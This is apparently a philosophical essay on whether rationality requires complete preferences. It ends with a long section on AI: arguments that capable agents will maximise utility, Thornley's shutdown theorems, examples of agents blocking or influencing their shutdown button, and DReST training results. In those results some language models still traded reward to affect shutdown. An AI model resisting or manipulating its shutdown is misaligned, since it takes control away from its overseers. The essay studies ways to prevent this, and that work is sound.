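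We can recognise a structural failure without knowing the person's circumstances, and largely without knowing what her attitudes are about. By that standard completeness looks structural, and Lederman classifies it that way. Completeness applies to any two options, and we can tell, without having a view about either career, that someone hasn't ranked law and music.

However, bogus requirements can have the same form. Alex Worsnip's *What is (in)coherence?* gives the example of a rule against hoping for something while thinking it 60% likely. Broome's *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013) takes rationality to consist in proper order among a person's mental states, but Broome admits he has no general method for telling which requirements are genuine and relies largely on intuition. Intuition doesn't help much in deciding whether completeness is a genuine requirement, because the two sides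 have different intuitions about it.

### Whether coherence is required as such

Some philosophers doubt that we have to be coherent for the sake of coherence. Niko Kolodny asked what reason anyone has to satisfy structural requirements. People normally adopt a belief because the evidence supports it, not because it would fit their other beliefs, so it is hard to see what part a reason to be coherent would play in their thinking. Kiesewetter, in *Review of Fitting Things Together*, compares coherence to grammar. We usually have reason to speak grammatically, because we want people to understand us, but the rules of grammar aren't plausibly reasons in themselves.

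Kiesewetter thinks that incoherence is irrational only because it guarantees a substantive mistake. If someone believes both that it is raining and that it isn't, her evidence must fail to support at least one of those beliefs, even if we can't tell which. This view gives little support to a completeness requirement. A person with a gap doesn't prefer law, doesn't prefer music, and isn't indifferent between them. Her gap would guarantee a mistake only if her reasons had to require one of those three attitudes. If Raz is right that some values are incomparable, her reasons sometimes require none of them. And even if every pair of options has a definite ranking, she may not have enough evidence to know it.

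The encyclopedia entry describes a common objection to the guarantee view. Suppose your reasons permit but don't require you to go to the supermarket, and you can get there only by bike. It is permissible to intend to go, and it is also permissible not to intend to cycle. But it seems irrational to intend to go, believe that you must cycle to get there, and still not intend to cycle. So states of mind that are each permissible may be irrational together.

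A defender of completeness could say the same about gaps. Perhaps the person can rationally lack a preference for law, lack a preference for music, or fail to be indifferent, but cannot rationally do all three at once. It is difficult to explain why, because none of the three absences commits her to anything, whereas in the supermarket case the intention to go commits you to cycling.

Kiesewetter's doubts extend to transitivity. If values are incomparable, a person's reasons might permit each preference in a cycle, and Worsnip takes such cases to show that a cycle can be irrational without any substantive mistake. Kiesewetter isn't sure that the cycle is irrational if it reflects no judgement about what is better and doesn't lead to circular intentions. Someone who accepts gaps in preferences but condemns all cycles therefore can't rely on Kiesewetter's view, and needs an account of coherence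 that treats gaps and cycles differently.

### Forbidding a clash and demanding an attitude

One difference between a cycle and a gap is that the preferences in a cycle conflict, while a gap is a missing preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Structural Rationality* explain that "coherence" in this debate usually means only that attitudes don't conflict, not that they support one another. The table compares four proposed requirements.

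| Requirement | A violation | Ways to comply |
|---|---|---|
| No cycles | Preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X | Give up any of the three preferences |
| Transitivity | Preferring X to Y and Y to Z, but not X to Z | Prefer X to Z, or give up either preference |
| Means to ends | Intending an end and believing a means necessary, but not intending the means | Intend the means, or give up the end or the belief |
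| Completeness | Neither preferring X or Y nor being indifferent | Prefer X, prefer Y, or become indifferent |

Transitivity is an awkward case because its usual form also requires an attitude. Someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z violates it if she has never compared X with Z. Bradley (2023), in a review of Worsnip's book *Fitting Things Together*, argues that as a structural requirement transitivity should only forbid cycles. This person would have to prefer X to Z only if she also had to rank them and keep her other two preferences, and Bradley doubts that coherence requires either. On this reading, transitivity only forbids conflicts among the attitudes she already has and, unlike completeness, doesn't require her to form new ones.

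### Means, ends and Buridan's ass

The requirement to intend the means to one's ends does seem to demand new attitudes. In Worsnip's example, you intend to tell a friend that her partner is cheating on her, and you believe that the only way to do it is to phone her today. If you keep both the intention and the belief, you must intend to phone her.

You could also comply with the means-end requirement by dropping the plan to tell her, but, as Lederman points out, nobody can complete her preferences by giving up an attitude. The means-end requirement calls for a particular intention, the intention to phone, and applies only because you already have an end. A person with no aims could never violate it, but if she had no preferences either, she would violate completeness with every pair of options.

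Like completeness, a rule that people must believe what follows from their beliefs would demand new attitudes. Broome applies this rule only to questions the person cares about, because otherwise she would have to believe many trivial consequences. We could limit completeness in the same way, so that she must rank law and music only if she cares how they compare. But someone can care very much about a question, such as whether an operation will succeed, and still suspend judgement. When one belief follows from others, those others supply the answer, whereas nothing in her attitudes settles how the two careers compare.

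A better model for completeness is Buridan's ass, which starves halfway between two identical bales of hay because it can't decide between them. The ass prefers either bale to starving and is indifferent between the bales. It ought to intend to eat one of them, but it doesn't matter which. Dietrich and colleagues call this a conditional-completeness requirement, meaning that anyone who has certain attitudes must also have at least one of several others. They doubt that rationality requires people to rank every pair of options, but they think there is a strong case that requirements like the ass's are genuine.

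So rationality can plausibly require an attitude without settling which one. But the ass needs an intention, and it can intend to go to the left-hand bale without preferring it. Dietrich and colleagues state the requirement for options that tie for best, but it extends easily to someone with gaps in their preferences, who must intend an option that maximality permits. The person deciding between law and music can do that without ranking the two.

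### Worsnip's test

Under Worsnip's proposed general test, a set of attitudes is incoherent if and only if part of what it is to have those attitudes is to be disposed to give up at least one of them under full transparency. Full transparency means that the person knows and consciously believes that she has the attitudes, without deceiving herself or keeping them in separate compartments of her mind. The set can include absences of attitudes, such as not having a certain intention.

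The test works well for means and ends. You might plan to tell your friend something, yet avoid phoning her by never thinking about the plan and the phone call together. But if you said, "I intend to tell her, I can do it only by phoning today, and I have no intention of phoning," you would seem to be joking. If you meant it, you would only wish to tell her, rather than intend to.

Worsnip gives a similar account of cycles. In his example, a philosopher is deciding how to spend Saturday. He prefers working on an article to volunteering at a homeless shelter, since the article matters and he can stay in his pyjamas. He prefers volunteering to watching television, because watching television seems callous by comparison. But he prefers television to the article, because he has had a tiring week. He can keep all three preferences while he considers one pair at a time. Once he has all three options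 clearly in mind, he will feel pressure to change something, and if he doesn't, Worsnip thinks the philosopher has only competing desires and not overall preferences.

A person with incomplete preferences can fully acknowledge the gap to herself. She can say, "I don't prefer law, I don't prefer music, and I'm not indifferent either," and be taken seriously. Many people say such things after months of thought. Bradley concludes that completeness is not a principle of structural rationality, because not everyone is disposed to revise incomplete preferences under full transparency.

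A defender could reply that people misreport their attitudes. Perhaps anyone who saw law and music clearly would rank them, and those who report a lasting gap have a vague or hidden preference. Worsnip accepts that people sometimes misreport. For instance, he doubts that philosophers who claim to knowingly believe a contradiction really have both beliefs. But in cases other than gaps, he can explain why the report must be wrong. A plan that persists despite a clear refusal to take the means, for example, is too weak to be an intention. If a gap remains after clear reflection, it is hard to say which of the person's attitudes would not be genuine. She can still care about money and about music, and the gap consists only of absent attitudes.

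*What (in)coherence is not* (2022) objects that the test doesn't apply to every combination of attitudes and that it counts people as incoherent merely for having a single attitude. The test also has trouble with weakness of will, since people seem able to judge clearly that they ought to do something yet not intend to do it. Worsnip responds that incoherence comes in degrees.

Gaps also pass a different test of coherence. In *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, Fullhart and Martinez propose that attitudes are coherent if it is logically possible for all of them to fit the world. If preferring X to Y fits the world only when X is better, the philosopher's three preferences can't all fit, because X can't be better than Y while Y is better than Z and Z is better than X. A gap passes because it contains no preference that could fail to fit.

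### A settled gap as an attitude

Someone who has thought about law and music for months differs from someone who has never considered either. She has concluded that she has no reason to rank one above the other or to treat them as equal, and we might well count that conclusion as an attitude. Chang's parity would be one version of such an attitude. Completeness would then forbid an attitude she has, and we could ask whether that attitude conflicts with her others.

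A settled gap in someone's preferences sometimes conflicts with her other preferences. Suppose she prefers a career in law to teaching and teaching to music, but has settled on leaving law and music unranked. If she sees all this together, she should feel some pressure to rank law above music or give up one of the other two preferences. A settled gap can also conflict with a belief. Regan, who thought that any two things are comparable in value, would contradict himself if he concluded that neither of two careers was better and that they weren't equally good.

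These conflicts depend on what else the person thinks, so they don't show that every settled gap is incoherent. To show that, one would have to show that the attitude is incoherent by itself, as Broome thinks a belief of the form "p and not p" is. It might be, if Dorr and colleagues are right that any two things that are good to some degree must be comparable in goodness. Someone who settled on a gap because she judged that neither career was better and that they weren't equally good would then believe something that couldn't be true. But this argument would rest on the meaning of "better", and it wouldn't apply to someone who had no preference and had drawn no conclusion about why.

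### Preferences that could be completed

Someone who thinks rational preferences can be incomplete can still accept a weaker requirement, coherent extendibility, which demands only that a person could complete her preferences without violating the other axioms. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2022), in *Abstract rationality*, similarly define a set of attitudes of any kind as consistent if some fully rational set contains it. Having only the attitudes in a consistent set may be irrational, but a fully rational person could have them all, perhaps along with others.

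Suzumura consistency requires that a person not strictly prefer Y to X if a chain of weak preferences leads from X to Y. Suzumura proved in 1976 that preferences satisfy this condition if and only if some complete and transitive ranking preserves all of them, keeping strict preferences strict and ties tied.

The condition is necessary because a transitive ranking that preserved every link in the chain would place X at least as high as Y, so it couldn't also place Y strictly above X. With finitely many options, we can show that the condition is also sufficient by building the ranking. We first add every weak preference that a chain implies. Suzumura consistency ensures that these additions never turn a strict preference into a tie. We then pick any remaining gap, fill it in either direction, add whatever now follows by transitivity, and repeat until no gaps are left.

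The career example passes this test. The person prefers the better-paid legal job (A+) to the other legal job (A), and no chain of preferences leads from A back to A+ through music (B). She could complete her preferences in five ways, by ranking music above both legal jobs, between them, below both, level with A+, or level with A.

She would fail, despite having no gaps, if she were instead indifferent between A and B and between B and A+, as in the loop described earlier. A single scale would have to give A the same score as B, and B the same score as A+, yet give A+ a higher score than A. Someone with a gap among three options always passes, because a loop among three options has to include all three pairs. With four or more options, a person can have both gaps and a loop, but filling the gaps wouldn't remove the loop.

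For gambles, coherent extendibility requires more than Suzumura consistency. Suppose someone prefers law to music but prefers a coin toss between music and teaching to a coin toss between law and teaching. If she ranks nothing else, her preferences contain no loop, and she could extend them to a complete and transitive ranking. But no such ranking would satisfy independence.

Bradley suggests that a single structural requirement yields transitivity if we assume completeness and Suzumura consistency if we don't. Van Hees and colleagues note that the two conditions are equivalent when a ranking is complete. So someone who gives up completeness can still explain what is wrong with a cycle.

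She isn't obliged to complete her preferences just because she can. If she has no evidence about whether the number of trees in a large park is even or odd, she should suspend judgement, even though she could adopt either belief without contradicting herself. Similarly, the five completions show that her preferences don't conflict, but they give her no reason to adopt any of the five.

She would also have to fill her gaps with some care. Dietrich and colleagues consider a rule of always coming to prefer one particular option to another. If she adopted such a rule and came to prefer law to music, but already preferred music to teaching and teaching to law, she would fill the gap but make her preferences cyclic. Cases like this are part of why they hold that reasoning cannot achieve completeness.

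### When reasons call for a ranking

She can suspend judgement about the trees in the park forever, but she may have to choose a career soon. If she will lose both the law firm's offer and the orchestra's unless she answers by Friday, she has a decisive reason to make up her mind. Like the ass, though, she needs only an intention, not a preference. If she accepts the legal job and the firm withdraws its offer while the orchestra's is still open, she can join the orchestra without thinking that she has ended up with the worse career.

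A ranking would be more useful if she couldn't take her choices one at a time. Suppose she will be at sea for a month and asks her brother to answer offers from law firms while the orchestra keeps a place open for her. If she tells him to follow his mood, he might reject a salary of 12 units and later accept one of 11. She has good reason to give him a cutoff, say 10 units, which settles how he should choose between music and any legal job. But the cutoff is only a policy, like the cocoa drinker's rule for ordering drinks, and she can still think that law at 11 units is no more worth choosing than music.

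She might go further and try to acquire preferences that match the cutoff, to make such decisions easier. Like the bliss offered for believing pigs can fly, this benefit could justify taking steps to change her attitudes, but it doesn't show that law at 11 units deserves to rank above music.

Sometimes a person with a gap in her preferences does ignore reasons that come from the options themselves. Someone who has no preference between keeping her life savings and betting them on a horse should prefer to keep them, even if her attitudes don't conflict. Her mistake is substantive, and we can identify it only by looking at the two options. Friday's deadline isn't evidence of a similar mistake about law and music, because it is an equally good reason to accept either job.

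## Whether capable AI systems must have complete preferences

Whether capable AI systems will have complete preferences may depend more on how engineers build them than on what rationality requires. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025) describes self-driving cars that choose a path by adding up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Such a car ranks every pair of paths, but engineers tune the weights until it drives reliably, and nobody claims that these weights are the right way to distribute risk on the road.

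Some writers on AI safety expect complete preferences for a more general reason, which would apply however engineers built the system. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro sketched their argument in 2008, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it:

1. Unless an agent acts as though it maximises expected utility, it is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
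3. So they will act as though they maximise expected utility.

Some writers argue that capable AI systems will avoid dominated strategies, and will therefore maximise expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. An agent that maximises expected utility has complete preferences, so the argument implies that capable systems will have them too. This matters to these writers because they think an agent that maximises expected utility would probably seek resources and resist shutdown, whatever its goals.

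Preferences here are dispositions to choose, so an agent's gaps would show up in how it responds to small sweetenings.

### The Complete Class Theorem

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that none of the theorems usually cited for the first premise establishes it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage take completeness as an axiom and are not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

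The Complete Class Theorem comes closest to what the argument needs. It concerns policies, which specify an action for each observation an agent might make. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. Suppose a delivery robot has three plans, with these scores:

| Plan | If it rains | If it stays dry |
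|---|---|---|
| Covered cart | 6 | 4 |
| Open cart | 0 | 10 |
| Wait | 2 | 5 |

Tossing a coin to choose between the carts gives an average score of 3 if it rains and 7 if it stays dry, so the coin toss dominates waiting. Waiting is also not the best plan at any probability of rain, because the covered cart is best when rain is more likely than not and the open cart is best when rain is less likely than not. A robot that avoids dominated plans therefore acts as though it had assigned a probability to rain.

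But the table already gives every result a single number. If the robot cares about both speed and keeping parcels dry, but has no rate for trading one against the other, nobody can fill in the table and the theorem doesn't apply. Thornley points out that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences over results, so it can't be a reason to expect them.

We could extend the theorem by scoring speed and dryness separately in each kind of weather. If the robot can randomise among finitely many plans, every undominated plan then maximises some weighted sum of the four scores. But the weights may favour speed in dry weather and dryness in the rain, and different undominated plans need different weights. We could find weights that fit whichever undominated plan the robot adopted, even if it had no ranking of those plans beforehand.

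In the online discussion of Thornley's argument, one commenter objected that any short English statement of a theorem leaves out some assumptions, and that earlier authors had merely left out completeness. The commenter also offered a small theorem about losses. Suppose an agent has a price for switching from any state of the world to any other, and no series of switches that ends where it started would lose the agent money overall. If the agent would pay to switch from state A to state B, and from B to C, then it would switch from C back to A only if someone paid it.

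Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it excludes only cycles, which is far from showing that the agent maximises expected utility. The theorem is compatible with gaps in an agent's preferences. For example, an agent that demands $4 to swap law for music and $4 to swap back has a price for both switches and never pays anything. The commenter and Thornley agreed that a case for AI risk also needs a reason to expect AI systems to pursue goals. They still disagreed mostly about whether earlier authors had made a mistake.

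### Whether AI systems will avoid exploitation

Without a theorem, the first premise has to rest on money-pump arguments. These concern what rationality requires, and may not support predictions about how AI systems will behave. Gustafsson's argument, for example, assumes decision-tree separability, which implies that a rational agent disregards options it has turned down. Even if rationality does require this, a particular AI system might not do it.

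Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that an exploitation argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model behaviour, but he doesn't defend this view. He concentrates on continuity, for which nobody has found such an argument. The closest anyone has come is to point out that an agent who violates continuity would pay a penny to avoid any risk, however small, of some terrible outcome. Paying may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss of the kind an exploitation argument needs.

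The second premise has some support. Developers work hard to make systems competent, the market favours competent systems, and AI increasingly helps to improve AI. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these pressures should make systems less exploitable. Bales accepts this argument in part but doubts that the pressures would make systems fully immune to exploitation. Company boards also face strong commercial pressure, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences.

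He thinks immunity to exploitation is worth less than it seems. An exploiter needs to know about the gaps in the system's preferences, want to use them, and have the relevant goods to trade. Someone who meets all these conditions could often take advantage of the system in another way, through fraud or better information, and complete preferences don't protect against that. Making the system immune also takes effort that developers could have spent on, say, teaching it about financial markets, and checking a large set of preferences against the axioms takes a lot of computation.

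Another problem arises when an AI system helps to train its successor. Bales's example involves cyclic preferences, but the problem also applies to gaps. Suppose a system has a gap between A and B, and trains a successor that prefers A to B. The successor will pay to swap B for A, which is no improvement by the first system's standards.

Bales therefore retreats to the weaker claim that the risk of exploitation will push AI systems towards expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations they often face or where exploitation is a serious danger. This seems right, and if it is, we should expect a trading system to have precise exchange rates between currencies, but not necessarily to rank every pair of possible futures.

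He also points out that the prediction is empty unless we restrict which utility functions count. An agent might pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. We can still say it maximises utility by supposing that it values a banana most at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. We could hide any gap in an agent's preferences the same way. If an agent chooses a music career over the better-paid of two law careers on Monday, then gives up music for the worse-paid one on Tuesday, we can say it values music less on Tuesdays.

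### How an agent might close its own gaps

An agent with incomplete preferences might see that it would do better with complete ones, even if outsiders never exploit it. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue this in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which retracts Wentworth's claim from four years earlier that a system with incomplete preferences need not follow a dominated strategy.

Their example is a pair of people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto any swap. These are their utilities for three toppings:

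| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni, so as a pair they have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings.

Suppose that half the time David and John have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. With their vetoes, they keep what they have. If they sign a contract in advance to give up both vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. David's average utility rises from 2 to 2.5 and John's from 1.5 to 2. The contract also gives the pair a complete ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

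If the second situation is three times as likely as the first, David loses from this contract, because he gives up anchovy too often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having John give up his veto and David give up his with probability 1/3. They still have anchovy three quarters of the time, but pepperoni replaces mushroom in the remaining quarter, and each gains 0.25 on average. If David keeps his veto, anchovy and pepperoni stay unranked, but both are now above mushroom, so a single utility function can give them the same number and fit all the pair's preferences.

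A single agent with a multi-utility representation resembles a pair like John and David. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such an agent has an incentive to complete its preferences by committing or modifying itself. Their argument, which they present as a sketch, assumes that John and David agree about which offers are likely, and that they think ahead when signing the contract but not when trading. Commenters added that contracts can be expensive, and that later trades can't reverse some choices, such as who gets the last place on a lifeboat.

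Thornley answered that the short-sighted veto causes the trouble, not the gaps in the agent's preferences. He proposed the Caprice Rule, under which an agent should not make a series of trades if another available series has a result at least as good on all its utility functions and better on at least one. It may choose arbitrarily among the rest. Suppose an agent has mushroom and knows that it can swap it for anchovy and then swap that for pepperoni. Pepperoni is better than mushroom on both utility functions, so the agent will give up the mushroom and end up with anchovy or pepperoni, which it can leave unranked. If it didn't know about the second swap, it might keep the mushroom, but then it wouldn't know of any loss that could prompt it to change its preferences.

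Wentworth objected that real agents rarely know which trades will be available, even if they know which are likely. Thornley replied that an agent can treat an uncertain offer as part of a lottery. Suppose an agent that takes anchovy has an even chance of being offered pepperoni, and would accept half the time. Taking anchovy then means a 1/4 chance of pepperoni and a 3/4 chance of anchovy. This lottery averages 2.75 on David's utilities and 1.5 on John's, while mushroom gives 1 and 2. Since the lottery is better on David's utilities and mushroom is better on John's, the agent has a preferential gap between them and may choose either without following a dominated strategy.

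This reply works when the uncertainty comes after the choice, but not when it comes before. In the case with two equally likely situations, no offer leads to another. An agent that waits to see which situation it is in has a gap each time, so it may refuse the offer in either situation. Yet planning to refuse both offers is worse than planning to accept both. The two plans have the same chance of anchovy, but the other possible outcome is mushroom if the agent refuses and pepperoni if it accepts. Accepting both therefore stochastically dominates refusing both, as the right-hand box did in Hare's example. No weighting of the two utility functions supports refusing both either, because accepting anchovy makes sense if David's utilities have at least 1/3 of the weight, and accepting pepperoni makes sense if they have at most 2/3.

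An agent could avoid this loss by applying the Caprice Rule to whole plans. It would rule out refusing both offers, choose one of the other three plans arbitrarily, and stick to it. But it would then act in both situations as though it had a single weighting. The more situations it plans for together, the fewer weightings fit its choices. So Wentworth and Lorell are right that planning ahead creates some pressure against preferential gaps, but this pressure applies only if the agent knows roughly what offers to expect and can keep to a plan.

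### Whether memory has the same effect

An agent can protect itself from Gustafsson's pump by never taking anything worse than an option it has turned down. This policy may also make the agent act as if its preferences had no gaps. Once it has turned down better-paid law for music, it will never give up music for worse-paid law, just as if it preferred music to worse-paid law.

Thornley accepts this, but says the agent will act as if its preferences were complete only once it has turned down enough options. For every pair of options with a gap between them, it must have turned down something it prefers to one of the two. That might take a very long time or never happen.

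How quickly an agent loses its gaps depends on how its options are related. In the career example, there is a gap between music and law at each whole-number salary from 7 to 14. Refusing law at 14 rules out law at all seven lower salaries, so a single choice can settle most of these gaps. An agent that repeatedly faces variations on a few options could therefore lose its gaps quickly. It could keep them longer by forgetting past refusals between tasks, but someone who knew this could split a money pump across two tasks.

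An agent can keep some gaps in its preferences no matter how many options it turns down. Suppose it compares options only with others of the same kind, and the best option of each kind is always available. Turning down the best option of one kind then rules out only the worse options of that kind. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* observes that the choice between the best options of different kinds therefore stays arbitrary.

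### Why designers might want gaps

This matters for AI safety because a gap in an agent's preferences might keep it from caring about when people shut it down. Thornley proved three theorems about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) lists the first theorem's conditions, which include transitivity, backward induction and indifference to whether the agent has tampered with the button. Under these conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to get it pressed.

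Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 if it keeps running and 4 if someone presses the button. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 50% chance of a press, so its expected utility is 7. If blocking the button cuts that chance to 10%, its expected utility is 9.4, so it blocks the button.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* summarises Thornley's second theorem, that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed. According to his third theorem, patient agents will make sacrifices to influence the button. Indifference about shutdown would help only until the task became slightly more rewarding, whereas a preferential gap, in which the agent neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them, could survive that change.

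Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything an agent does and encounters before it shuts down. According to *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), the hope is that preferences between trajectories of the same length would make the agent pursue its goals well, while the lack of preference between different lengths would stop it from spending resources to hasten or delay shutdown.

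The pizza example suggests that an agent may have a reason to interfere with shutdown even if it never prefers a long trajectory to a short one. Suppose an early and a late shutdown are equally likely, and the agent would earn 1 coin before an early shutdown and 5 before a late one. It can postpone an early shutdown and earn 5 coins, and it can bring a late one forward and earn 2. If it does both, half its trajectories are still short, but the short ones now earn 2 coins instead of 1, and the long ones still earn 5. An agent that plans across both cases therefore has a reason to interfere in each. Designers would need something besides the gap in its preferences to prevent this.

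Thorstad doubts the theorems show that shutdown is so difficult in the cases that matter most. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an AI system might want to keep running until people ask it to stop. The request could convince it that continuing would be disastrous, or the system might care about doing what people ask. In the second case, it isn't indifferent to tampering with the button, so the first theorem doesn't apply. Thornley thinks an aversion to tampering would be hard to train. Thorstad replies that training this particular aversion is necessary only if the agent would otherwise ignore an urgent request.

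*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* also handles shutdown without making the machine's preferences incomplete. Its proposal gives the shutdown instruction priority over every other task, so no amount of success at a task can make up for disobeying. This violates continuity but not completeness. The incomplete preferences in the title are the human's. If a system forces someone to choose between answers she can't rank, she may choose differently on different occasions, and the system may take her for an unreliable judge and defer to her less. A system that recognises that her preferences are incomplete can avoid that mistake.

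According to Wang, many AI systems have trouble recognising preference gaps. Scoring options with a weighted sum rules gaps out. Another common method lists every option that no alternative beats on all objectives, but the list doesn't show whether those options are tied or unranked, or whether one is clearly preferable. For example, a consumer might be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, or might have a gap between them, and the list would be the same. Wang also thinks AI systems lack the autonomy to resolve a hard choice by revising their own objectives, as people sometimes do, and is unsure whether we should want them to have it.

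*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that expected-utility maximisation is neither necessary for rational agency nor the only workable target for design. It suggests that engineers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a limited task but don't fit any overall utility function.

### Training agents to have gaps

Researchers have begun to train agents with Thornley's proposal in mind. Their reward function, called DReST, is meant to make an agent choose at random between trajectory lengths while doing as well as it can within each length. They measure the first aim with a score called neutrality:

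Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l),

where P(l) is the probability that the agent's trajectory has length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the same length 90% of the time scores about 0.47. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of its trajectory. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, simple agents moving around small grids learned to be both useful and neutral.

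Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to more complex agents and to language models. Their grid agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than agents with a conventional reward, depending on the training algorithm. They also tested the language models on a new kind of problem, in which a model could give something up to influence when it would shut down. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that DReST training cut the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. For both models, the share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less.

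An indifferent agent might also choose at random, but it would stop doing so if one option were sweetened. Thorstad applies this test to the grid agents. He describes a grid where pressing a button extends the game from two steps to five, and points out that a fully neutral agent would still choose each length half the time, however many coins the extra steps offered. We would expect this insensitivity from an agent with a preferential gap. Thorstad objects to it because an agent that could do much more good by running longer would still stop early half the time. The usefulness score doesn't count this loss, since it compares an agent only with others whose trajectories have the same length.

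The language models still gave something up to influence shutdown fairly often, so the training weakened the tendency but did not remove it. A harder test would let an agent commit in advance to a plan covering many possible shutdowns, since an agent with incomplete preferences has the most to gain in that setting by acting as if its preferences were complete.
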